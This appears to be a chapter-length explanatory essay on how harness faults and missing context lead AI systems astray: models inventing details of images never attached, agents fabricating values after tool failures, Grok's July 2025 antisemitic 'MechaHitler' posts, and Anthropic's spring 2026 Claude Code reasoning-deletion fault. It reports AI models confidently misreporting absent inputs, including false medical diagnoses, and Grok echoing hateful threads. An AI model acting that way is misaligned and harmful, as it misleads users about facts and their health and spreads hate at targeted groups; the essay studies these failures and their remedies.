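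Many models describe images they never received. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images they never attached. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates. They sent them without further instructions to models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model checked whether each reply said the image was missing or expressed any doubt. On average, the models confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time. The researchers call these descriptions mirages.

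The invented details were specific. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and said a crowd had exactly 98 people.

Prompts that are common in evaluations made mirages more frequent. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", most models described absent images 90% to 100% of the time. Developers use such instructions because they improve accuracy when the image is there, but they can make mirages more likely when an upload fails.

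When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that were never attached, its answers leaned towards serious illness. They tested five kinds of image, including a mole and a brain scan, 200 times each. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment. The prompt asked for a final diagnosis and falsely stated that one image was attached, which pushed the model towards giving a diagnosis. A real harness could insert the same false statement if it counted the files a user selected instead of those that arrived.

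### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed. They compared the results with the models' normal scores:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 got 76.0% right with the images and 47.9% without them, for a mirage score of 63%. Across the six benchmarks, models kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average without the images.

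Guessing explains part of this, since it gets 25% of four-option questions and 50% of yes-or-no questions right on average. But 47.9% is nearly twice what guessing would achieve on MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the wording of questions gives hints, that some diseases are more common than others, and that models may have seen some of the questions in training. Newer models can also answer many visual questions without the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, answered correctly without it, although using five models raises the chance that one guesses correctly.

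To find out how well a model could do from hints alone, Asadi and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from the public part of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, though the radiologists had presumably not practised on 100,000 similar questions. The result shows how predictable the test is, since the model could not interpret a real patient's X-ray.

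Developers therefore can't tell from a high score that the images arrived. A score of 48% on MMMU-Pro could come from a weak model that received every image or from GPT-5.1 with none. Partial losses are even harder to spot. If a harness dropped the images from one question in ten, GPT-5.1's score would fall only from 76.0% to about 73%, which a developer might easily attribute to a prompt change.

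A high score also does not confirm that the model used the images it received. Asadi and colleagues removed from MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full set but 15.4% on the 240 questions left. Some drop was inevitable because the filter also removes easy questions, but the images evidently helped with few of the remaining questions.

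Some tests do reveal when images are missing. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA got 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions right with images and 50% without them, which is chance, because the questions gave no useful hints. Without the images, LLaVA still answered "no" every time instead of pointing out that there was nothing to look at.

### Dividing the blame

Describing a missing image is the hardest failure to blame on the harness alone, among those that begin outside the model. In the mole case, the repair test points to the harness, because the model could have described the real photograph if the upload had worked, but the conduct test points to the model, because nothing in its context supported a description of any mole.

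The harness still bears some responsibility because it passed on the patient's question, which assumes a picture is there, without checking for one. The surrounding software also affects how the model responds. Asadi and colleagues noticed that companies' own chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than the models did through developer interfaces. When "Number of attachments: 1" was added to the prompt, the apps and developer interfaces had similar mirage rates. A model that relies on that false line is less to blame than one that received only the question.

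Some models sometimes refuse to answer when an image is missing, so models don't have to invent one. *JMed48k* (2026) removed the images from Japanese medical licensing questions. GPT-5 refused to answer 11.2% of them and GPT-5 mini refused 20.3%, explaining, for example, that the figure was missing. The other models almost never refused.

Whether a model refuses also depends on the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs, without the photographs. Three of the models never refused. Gemma 4 31B refused all 300 questions about whether two views were consistent and 293 of 300 about which objects were closer together, but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count objects. All the prompts required a fixed answer format, but only the counting prompt also forbade explanation, which may have discouraged refusals.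 A developer who tested only the first two types would have concluded that Gemma reliably notices missing images.

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to report objects in images it never received. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look*, replaced images with empty placeholders and asked models whether the image contained a particular object. Gemma 4 12B answered "yes" 42.9% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 2.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 46,000 examples raised Qwen's figure to 31.2%. When the researchers added exercises in locating the visible part of an image, the figure was 0.8%, and the model still recognised objects in real images about as well as before. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own photographs could therefore introduce this weakness by accident. However, the test counts "no" as correct, so a model can score well without ever mentioning that the image is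 missing.

Asking a model whether it has enough information is not a reliable safeguard. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, by withholding one of two inputs. In one task, the models named a film's genres from only its poster or only its plot summary. Restoring the missing input changed the median model's answer for 70.1% of films, but the median model expected a change no more than 9.6% of the time on any of the four tasks. Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, so the 70.1% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The paper calls it a "silent sufficiency failure" when a model declares its input sufficient but changes its answer after receiving the rest.

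Models respond very differently to the same missing input, so by the exchange test, a model that invents a picture is partly at fault. At least one developer, Anthropic, now tracks the problem as a fault of the model. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs".

The cause inside the model is uncertain. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from hints in the text. In the other, it forms a false internal representation of an image and answers as if it had seen one. The paper reports patterns in two open models that fit this account, but it does not show that the patterns cause the answers. If the account is right, removing hints from the text would not prevent the second kind.

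### Empty results and truncated files

Text can also fail to arrive, for example when a tool returns nothing or a file is cut short. *AgentAbstain* (2026) sets a sensible standard for this. If a necessary tool keeps failing, the agent should report the failure or label what it could not verify, rather than make up the missing information.

Agents meet this standard more often when the fault is obvious. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents tasks with real files and databases, and introduced faults into their tools. In one experiment, the fault always occurred at the same point and only the tool's output varied.

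| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The share of honest failures hardly changed, but agents reached the right answer more often after a denial than after partial data, probably because only the denial gave them a reason to look for the data elsewhere. In another run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent reported total revenue of $32,000, but the correct figure was $48,750.

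Kaynar and colleagues call that answer a fabrication, which seems harsh. The agent correctly added up the rows it had, and if nothing marked the table as incomplete, its answer passes the conduct test. In this respect, a truncated table is more like an undated policy page than a missing photograph. Telling agents never to invent values reduced false answers after a permission error from 15% to 6%, but did not reduce them after partial results, where the rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it.

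*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest far less often when a tool reported an explicit error. The researchers asked the model for values such as an account balance and made the tool return something unusable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value or a false reason for withholding one. None of the replies was dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported "ok" and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". That figure includes replies that repeated the placeholder as if it were the answer.

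The rate was 8.1% with empty results and 3.5% with truncated ones. The second rate is low because the cut here always removed the one value the user wanted, so the gap was easy to see. The gap is harder to see in the sales table, because half the table still has rows to add up.

### Checking inputs before calling the model

The simplest remedy is for the harness to check that every input is present before it calls the model. In the mole example, ordinary code can compare the number of files the patient selected with the number of images in the finished request, and confirm that each image opens. If an image is missing, the harness prompts the patient to send it again instead of calling the model. This check needs no extra model call and works no matter how prone the model is to mirages.

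If the harness also tells the model how many images there are, it should count the images in the finished request. A number copied from the upload form would be wrong if an upload had failed, and Asadi and colleagues found that an incorrect statement like this encourages mirages. When several agents pass work along, each handover needs its own check, because an image can reach the first agent but be lost before the third.

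For text, a tool can report how many rows it found, so the harness can detect when some are missing. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning silent failures into explicit errors before the model reads them. They have not tested this, but none of the replies after explicit errors were dishonest, which is a good reason to try it.

A prompt that required the model to begin each reply with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed reduced dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%. The experiment used only unusable tool results, so it doesn't show how often the line would lead a model to reject a good one.

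Checking that an image is present will not catch every problem. If the patient forgets to attach the photograph, the harness has no attachment to look for, so the check passes. The harness could still add a line stating that the message has no attachments. A black frame or another patient's X-ray would also pass, as would an image that the model then ignores.

Asadi and colleagues propose detecting ignored images by asking the same question with and without the image and comparing the answers. They report that a system for reading heart scans eliminated mirages by combining this comparison with other cross-checks. The method requires extra model calls, and matching answers don't prove that the model ignored the image, because the text alone may have been enough to answer the question. The comparison makes most sense where a mistake could do serious harm, as with a possible melanoma.

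## Old instructions restored by mistake: Grok on X in July 2025

A harness can also add text that should not be in the context. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software update that had put retired instructions back into the bot's context. Unlike an outdated refund policy, which gives a model one wrong fact, an outdated instruction can change how the model treats everything else it reads.

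X users call the bot by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in public. xAI explained the failure late on Friday, 11 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* reproduces the explanation in full. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, apparently code that prepares the model's input. The update unexpectedly appended a set of instructions that xAI no longer intended to use. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm, just over 16 hours after the update.

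By then neo-Nazi accounts had goaded the bot into recommending "a second Holocaust", and other users had got it to write violent rape stories, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

### Finding the responsible lines

The appended text that xAI published has 11 items. None mentions Jews or Hitler, and most look harmless. The bot was to reply in the language of the post, admit when it was guessing, leave out links and aim for "truth-seeking and neutrality".

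To find the lines that mattered, xAI ran ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a system to see what changes. If S is the full set of added lines and v(S) is the share of bad replies with that set in the context, the effect of line i is

effect(i) = v(S) − v(S without i)

A large positive value means that the bot behaves better without the line. But removing lines one at a time can mislead. If either of two lines is enough to make the bot copy a hostile tone, removing just one changes nothing, so both look harmless. A tester should also try each line alone in a clean prompt. xAI mentioned only "multiple ablations and experiments" and published no rates, so it's unclear how thoroughly it checked.

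xAI blamed three lines in the old instructions. The first described the bot as plain-speaking and unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engaging the user above its own values and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech. The lines made the bot copy the style of threads it would normally just answer. The bot's replies also become part of the thread, so one bad reply can make another more likely.

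*No Grok No* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes a thread in which a user posted that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". When someone asked what there was to know, Grok listed ideological biases in Hollywood, including "anti-white stereotypes". When another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, Grok named Jewish executives. Mowshowitz presents this exchange as an earlier sign of the problem than the Hitler posts but doesn't say when it happened. If it happened before 11 pm on 7 July, the update can't have caused it.

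### Whether the model was at fault

xAI wrote that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". As a description of what changed on 7 July, this may well be true. xAI reported that no other service using its models was affected, and Mowshowitz had already noted that the private version of Grok seemed normal. If both versions ran the same model, something outside the model must explain the difference.

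They may not have run the same model. According to Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Wyatt Walls, an experienced tester of language models, suspected that xAI had quietly put its next model, Grok 4, on X before the official launch. The evidence is thin. The bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 also tends to take its lead from Musk.

xAI had commercial reasons to clear the model. It launched Grok 4 that same week, and the headline of Lawler's *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* notes that Tesla was putting Grok in its cars. The company's first reactions had also pointed towards the model. On 8 July, the Grok account wrote that users' reports helped xAI "update the model where training could be improved", and the next day Musk called the bot "too compliant to user prompts".

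xAI had also changed the bot's public instructions shortly before the incident. Fortune (2025) dates this change to Monday, 7 July, while Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, places it over the holiday weekend just before. The new text allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* blamed it for the posts. Walls, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed to a larger edit that had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. That edit could have made the bot more willing to repeat a thread, but xAI's explanation doesn't mention it.

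xAI did carry out something close to the repair test. After deleting the appended lines, it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and reported that the problem was gone. But it had made other changes too. It restructured the system's code, and the Grok account announced a measure to block hate speech before the bot posts. xAI also withdrew the permission for politically incorrect claims from the prompt for Grok 3, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Unless the simulations excluded these changes, any of them could have contributed to the improvement.

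xAI hasn't published the number of threads it simulated, how often it repeated them, or how many bad replies the faulty prompt produced in the same simulation. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the work because the company removed offending posts. Mowshowitz also warns that messages to Grok can include invisible instructions, so even a screenshot may not show everything the model read.

In the exchange test, other companies' models would receive the same threads and instructions. Anyone can try a rough version because the appended lines are public, but xAI did not report doing so in its statement. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would not have reacted this way to the line about politically incorrect claims. He was giving an opinion, and about a different line from the three that xAI later named.

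The New York Times tested Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, but its answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Prompts could therefore change Grok's answers a good deal, but not on every subject. This makes it less likely that three lines about style produced the antisemitism by themselves. The threads probably supplied much of the content, and the model may have been unusually prone to copying it.

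There is some evidence of that readiness on other days. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations with the bot between March and October 2025. Automatic filters flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, or 0.09%. Reviewers found that most of these came after users asked the bot to play a character or sent hostile messages whose tone it copied. Grok insulted a user in one reply on 17 March, nearly four months before the update, although the retired lines may still have been in use then. The filters found no threats or attacks on people's identity, even though the period includes 8 July. The worst posts had probably disappeared before the researchers could collect them, so the true rate is likely higher.

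The worst replies also fail the conduct test. None of the published instructions called for praise of Hitler, and an instruction to reflect a post's tone is a poor reason to repeat its hatred. By xAI's own account, the bot followed earlier posts when it could have refused. xAI's explanation of what triggered the failure is reasonable, but the model is still partly at fault because it took the harness's bad instructions much too far.

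Training a model to rank some instructions above others may not have helped here, because the developer's own instructions were to imitate users. In a risk framework published that August, xAI (2025) described teaching its models to obey an "instruction hierarchy". Such a hierarchy usually puts the developer's instructions above text from users.

### The meme that returned through search

On 15 July, xAI reported another problem, this time with Grok 4. xAI said users had asked the model "What is your surname?" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The model has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

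The first incident led to the second through web search. The bot produced the name "MechaHitler" on 8 July, and people repeated it in posts, jokes and news stories. xAI deleted the retired instructions, but this material stayed online. Grok 4's search later found some of it, and the harness put it into the context as a web result. Each time Grok 4 gave "MechaHitler" as its surname, it could create new material for later searches to find.

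A mistake in an agent's history normally lasts only as long as the conversation. Once it is on the web, it can reach other users and later models, and it may look like independent confirmation. Suppose the shop's refund agent reads the old policy page and wrongly tells a customer that the limit is 30 days, and the customer repeats this on the shop's help forum. If the agent's search covers the forum, the next agent may find both the page and the post, which would look like separate sources even though the post only repeats what the first agent took from the page.

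The bot on X is especially exposed to this because it uses X posts as evidence, and its own replies are X posts. In one conversation reproduced by Migliarini and colleagues, it answered a question about illegal guns in Ontario partly from what X users were saying. A harness could exclude posts from the bot's own account, but it would miss screenshots, paraphrases and news reports of its replies. Catching those would require tracing each claim to its origin, which is difficult once people have reworded it.

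In the surname case, the search results may have been accurate, since the bot had used the name. Grok 4 mistakenly treated a report of a malfunction as a fact about its identity. It should have answered that it had no surname, so the model was partly at fault as well.

xAI responded by changing the prompt again. The new text, which Willison quotes, warned that outside sources could not be trusted on Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and told the model to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked". This should help with questions about Grok itself, but it doesn't stop the bot's other mistakes from returning through search.

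Grok 4 had a related habit of looking up Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought. The Decoder reported that xAI had promised "a fix to the underlying model" in a comment added to the prompt by 13 July. xAI evidently didn't expect a prompt change to be enough to fix this habit.

### What xAI changed

After the July incident, xAI reported adding monitoring and "pre-release processes" for the bot. It also promised to publish the bot's new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Techdirt notes that xAI had already started publishing its prompts after an incident in May, but people who read them in July blamed different lines from the ones xAI later named. A separate piece of code had added the retired lines, so they apparently did not appear in the public file.

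Catching this kind of fault requires inspecting the text that the harness sends to the model. A program could compare that text with an approved copy after every code change and block the release if they differed. This check would have caught the 11 extra items before any user saw their effects. Reading the text would be a weaker check, because two of the three lines that xAI blamed look like ordinary advice on style.

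xAI already had tests that might have exposed the problem. According to its statement, it tests each new model together with the bot's prompt and tools, using the range of personalities found on X. But the statement describes these tests as a step in connecting a new model to the bot. It doesn't reveal whether the code update of 7 July went through them.

Two earlier changes to Grok's instructions had also caused problems. In February 2025, the bot refused for a time to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. In May, the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when a user asked about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial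 AI*.

The company's later documents give little sign that it now reviews or tests such changes before release. Its August 2025 framework listed system prompts among its safeguards, so an unchecked edit to one is a safety matter, but the framework did not mention the July incident or any procedure for approving edits. A new framework that December (xAI, 2025) added that reviews before deployment assess benchmark results and how well the safeguards work. It still described no procedure for prompt changes and did not list prompts among the information xAI might publish. The June 2026 edition (xAI, 2026) applied the company's risk process to "various checkpoints or versions of a model", before and after deployment, but a new prompt for an unchanged model may not count as a new version.

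xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful chat requests, even when testers tried to get round its safeguards. These tests cover the model, whereas the July failure depended on the bot's full instructions and live threads.

It is also unclear whether xAI has kept publishing its prompts. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products, though he may not have counted xAI as a major lab. xAI may have a careful review process that it keeps private, but the clearest public sign of one is still the brief mention of "pre-release processes" in its July 2025 statement.

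## Reasoning deleted between turns: the Claude Code fault of spring 2026

In March 2026, an update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly deleted the agent's own reasoning from its context, whereas the Grok update had added text that didn't belong there. Anthropic has explained this failure in much more detail than xAI gave about Grok. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's post-mortem from 23 April, traced weeks of complaints about poor work to three unrelated changes.

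| Change | Kind | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | Setting | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Context assembly | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| New system prompt line limiting length | Context assembly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks. Claude Code sends it as a separate setting, so the first change did not alter the context. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results with much less waiting, and it wrongly expected users to prefer the shorter wait. It restored the higher default after users complained.

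The overlap made complaints hard to interpret. Of the three changes, only the effort setting could explain a bad session on 15 March, and only the deletion could explain one on 9 April, but both were active for nearly two weeks in between. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files. The files showed that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and lost reasoning could each have this effect, so the audit supports the complaints but doesn't show how much each contributed.

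### How one deletion became many

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that at each step the model can see why it made earlier edits and tool calls. Claude Code also depends on prompt caching, in which the provider stores the computation for text the model has already read and charges less when a new request begins with the same text. Cached text costs 5% to 50% of the normal price, depending on the provider (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, 2026).

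Claude Code's cache expires after an hour without activity. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained on the forum Hacker News that someone who returns to a session of 900,000 tokens after a longer break has to pay to process all of them again. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, reading the history costs ten times as much as it would have without the break. The team tried removing old tool results, old messages or old reasoning from such sessions, and Cherny wrote that removing reasoning "performed the best".

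Claude Code was supposed to leave out old reasoning only once, on the first request after a long break, because that request would miss the cache anyway. It would tell Anthropic's API (the interface through which programs call the model) to omit the old reasoning, then go back to sending the full reasoning history.

But once a session had been idle for over an hour, the code sent the instruction to keep only the latest reasoning with every later request, until the user closed the program. According to *Context editing*, Anthropic's guide to the feature involved, a new user message starts a new turn, and at this setting the API then clears the reasoning from all earlier turns. So if a user sent a message while the agent was partway through a task, the API cleared even the reasoning behind that task.

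In a hypothetical case, a developer asks the agent to simplify some code and goes to lunch for 90 minutes. Before lunch, the agent had worked out that one odd-looking line must stay because another program depends on it. When the developer returns, that reasoning is gone, by design. The agent works out again that the line must stay, and it was meant to remember this from then on. Because of the fault, the developer's next message erases this conclusion too. The agent can still see which files it read and what it changed, but not its reasons.

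Users saw an agent that seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic believes the same fault caused this, because each deletion changed the text so that it no longer matched the cache.

Missing reasoning may also have made the model write more. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn without its earlier reasoning and 3,600 with it. Anthropic now warns developers in *Preserved thinking* that dropping its own models' reasoning "can significantly increase output tokens".

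The agent did little wrong by the conduct test. The API leaves a placeholder when it clears a tool result, but the guide mentions none for cleared reasoning. The model may therefore have had no sign that anything was missing. Willison (2026) concluded in a blog post that the models "were not to blame". Anthropic fixed the code on 10 April but hasn't reported rerunning affected sessions with their reasoning restored, as the full repair test would require.

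The session history would have been misleading for such a rerun. The API removes the reasoning on Anthropic's servers, but the calling program keeps a complete copy, so an engineer who read that copy would have found all the reasoning in place.

### Why reviews and tests missed it

The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), automated verification, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The fault involved the API, the model's reasoning and Claude Code's handling of context together, so a reviewer who looked at only one of them could easily have missed it.

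The fault also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Even a test that simulated a long break could have passed, because the first request after the break was supposed to drop old reasoning. To catch the fault, the test had to send at least one more message and check what the model received with it.

Many people work in stale sessions, which Anthropic called a "corner case". Willison had 11 open when he wrote his post and estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in new ones. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the Hacker News discussion of the post-mortem, another user described planning a task with Claude, starting it, and then leaving for a coffee or another project, often for more than an hour. Someone testing a new feature has little reason to wait that long.

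Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One was an internal-only test of how Anthropic's servers queue messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic doesn't explain how the display change suppressed the fault. The company took more than a week to find the fault's cause.

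Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automatic reviewer again. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a reviewing model needs both enough context and enough ability, though Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran each model. Opus 4.7 had not been released when the change went out in March.

Another warning sign may have been the share of requests that matched the cache. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a member of the Claude Code team who said the team monitors this rate and treats a low one as an incident. The deletion fault should have lowered the rate in stale sessions, but an average over all sessions could have hidden the drop. Anthropic hasn't said whether the alert went off. According to the current guide, the API's responses also include the number of turns of reasoning it cleared, so Claude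 Code could check for a session that keeps clearing reasoning after its first request.

### How much lost reasoning matters

Anthropic published no measurement of how much worse Claude worked without its earlier reasoning. Experiments with other models give very different answers. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, ran eight open models on tasks that take several turns and require tools. They deleted all reasoning from earlier turns but kept the actions and results, then calculated

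Δ = (success rate with reasoning kept) − (success rate with reasoning deleted)

The effect of deletion across the eight models ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3. Size did not explain the difference, since models with 32 billion parameters covered almost the whole range. Some models repeated the same tool calls after the deletion, much as Claude Code's users described. None of the eight was Claude, and results this varied are a poor basis for predicting how another model would behave. In an earlier test on the same family of tasks, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping reasoning improved results by only about 2% to 5%.

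The timing of deletion also matters. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues ran two coding agents on 100 real software problems, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and many ways of deleting history. The number of problems solved fell significantly in 5 of 42 comparisons when they kept the two most recent steps intact, and in 19 of 42 when they deleted material immediately. Removing tool results did more damage than removing reasoning, which supports Cherny's account of why his team chose to delete reasoning.

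The original plan was therefore defensible, at least for some models. The fault was closer to immediate deletion, because a new message could remove reasoning the agent had just written. The fault also undid the saving. With cached text at a tenth of the normal price, none of the 42 comparisons with delayed deletion showed lower costs, and 26 showed significantly higher ones. Deleting reasoning once, after the cache has expired, avoids this problem because no cached text remains by then.

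### The 25-word limit

The third change was a line in the system prompt telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line with the model on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations on the prompt, as xAI had on Grok's instructions, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reverted the prompt on 20 April.

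Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its size. A drop in one of many evaluations could be chance, but the same drop in two models is less likely to be. Anthropic also wrote that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so testing it in the old prompt might not have revealed the harm.

Even a suitable evaluation can miss a loss this small. Suppose an agent solves 80% of tasks, and adding a line to its prompt reduces this to 77%. With 500 separate tasks for each version of the prompt, the measured difference has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a real drop of 3 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 2,900 tasks per version, or somewhat fewer if both versions are tested on the same tasks.

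Anthropic doesn't explain why the limit hurt coding. The agent may use the text between tool calls as notes that it rereads at later steps. If so, the 25-word limit would leave it with less record of its reasons, a milder version of the deletion fault's effect.

Some users doubted that the line was completely gone. InfoQ reported that a Reddit user still found instructions telling Claude to be brief in the prompt after the revert, and said that countering them improved Claude's work. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression is weak evidence, and the remaining instructions may have been different from the line that was removed.

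### Poor work rather than danger

The reported harms were bad code, wasted time and wasted usage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that many were angry because the company had at first implied nothing was wrong. None of these accounts describes an agent destroying data or taking other dangerous actions because of the faults.

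The closest thing to a safety concern was defective software. Nolan quotes Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, who warned that beginners might not notice serious defects. His team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan doesn't explain how they calculated that figure. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. Two older Claude models had done so in 50% and 51% of tasks, so those tests don't show a decline.

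The same fault could do more damage in an agent with wider powers. An agent's reasons for not doing something often appear only in its reasoning. For example, an agent cleaning up a database might find that a table that looks abandoned still feeds the payroll system, and leave it alone. No user gave that as a rule, so pinning would not preserve it. If the harness deletes the reasoning, the agent will later see only the cleanup request and a table that looks abandoned. It might check again, but as with Yue's inbox, a tool that requires approval for deletions would be safer.

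### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced several remedies, most of which correspond to a particular gap.

| Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Many staff used a different version from customers | More staff will use the exact public version |
| Automatic reviewers lacked some of the relevant code | The review tool will accept additional repositories |
| The evaluations were too narrow to detect the prompt line's effect | Every prompt change will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, along with line-by-line removal tests |
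| Prompt changes were hard to review | New tools make them easier to inspect and audit |
| A line meant for Opus 4.7 also reached older models | Instructions in Anthropic's own CLAUDE.md file require such changes to apply only to the intended model |
| Changes that could reduce quality reached users too quickly | Longer trial periods, more evaluations and gradual releases |

Anthropic also reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised to explain product decisions more openly, which should help users but won't detect faults.

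The list includes no test of stale sessions. Having more staff use the public version will help only if they leave sessions idle and no other experiment hides the problem, as the display change did. Gradual release would limit how many people are affected, but Anthropic promised it only for changes that could reduce the quality of the model's work. The deletion was meant to save money and time, so an engineer might not have classified it that way. Anthropic may well have added a test for this bug without announcing it.

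The company had made similar promises before. In September 2025 it published a post-mortem about an earlier decline, which it traced to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models, as Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic*. A user in the Hacker News discussion asked why the additional quality evaluations promised then had not caught the new faults. One reason may be that the earlier bugs were in a different part of the system.

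### Later changes and reports

Since 31 August 2026, Anthropic's API has rejected some requests in which a developer has altered the part of the conversation that precedes a piece of the model's reasoning. The rule covers new accounts on several recent models, and all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Developers can instead have the API drop the affected reasoning, and it then reports which parts it dropped. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, but it also reveals some accidental losses. It would not have caught the April fault, because it exempts deletions that the API itself makes.

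Users have since reported another loss of context, in idle sessions. *`Compacted while idle, before the prompt cache expired` が出たときにまず見ること* (claudehowto, October 2026) describes two complaints that Claude Code had compacted such sessions. One user with a million-token window reported compactions at 384,502 and 674,652 tokens, far below the limit. The other complained that there was no warning and no way to turn it off. Claude Code displays a message about the compaction, so this looks like a deliberate way to avoid the cost of an expired cache, not a bug. The post includes no response from Anthropic.

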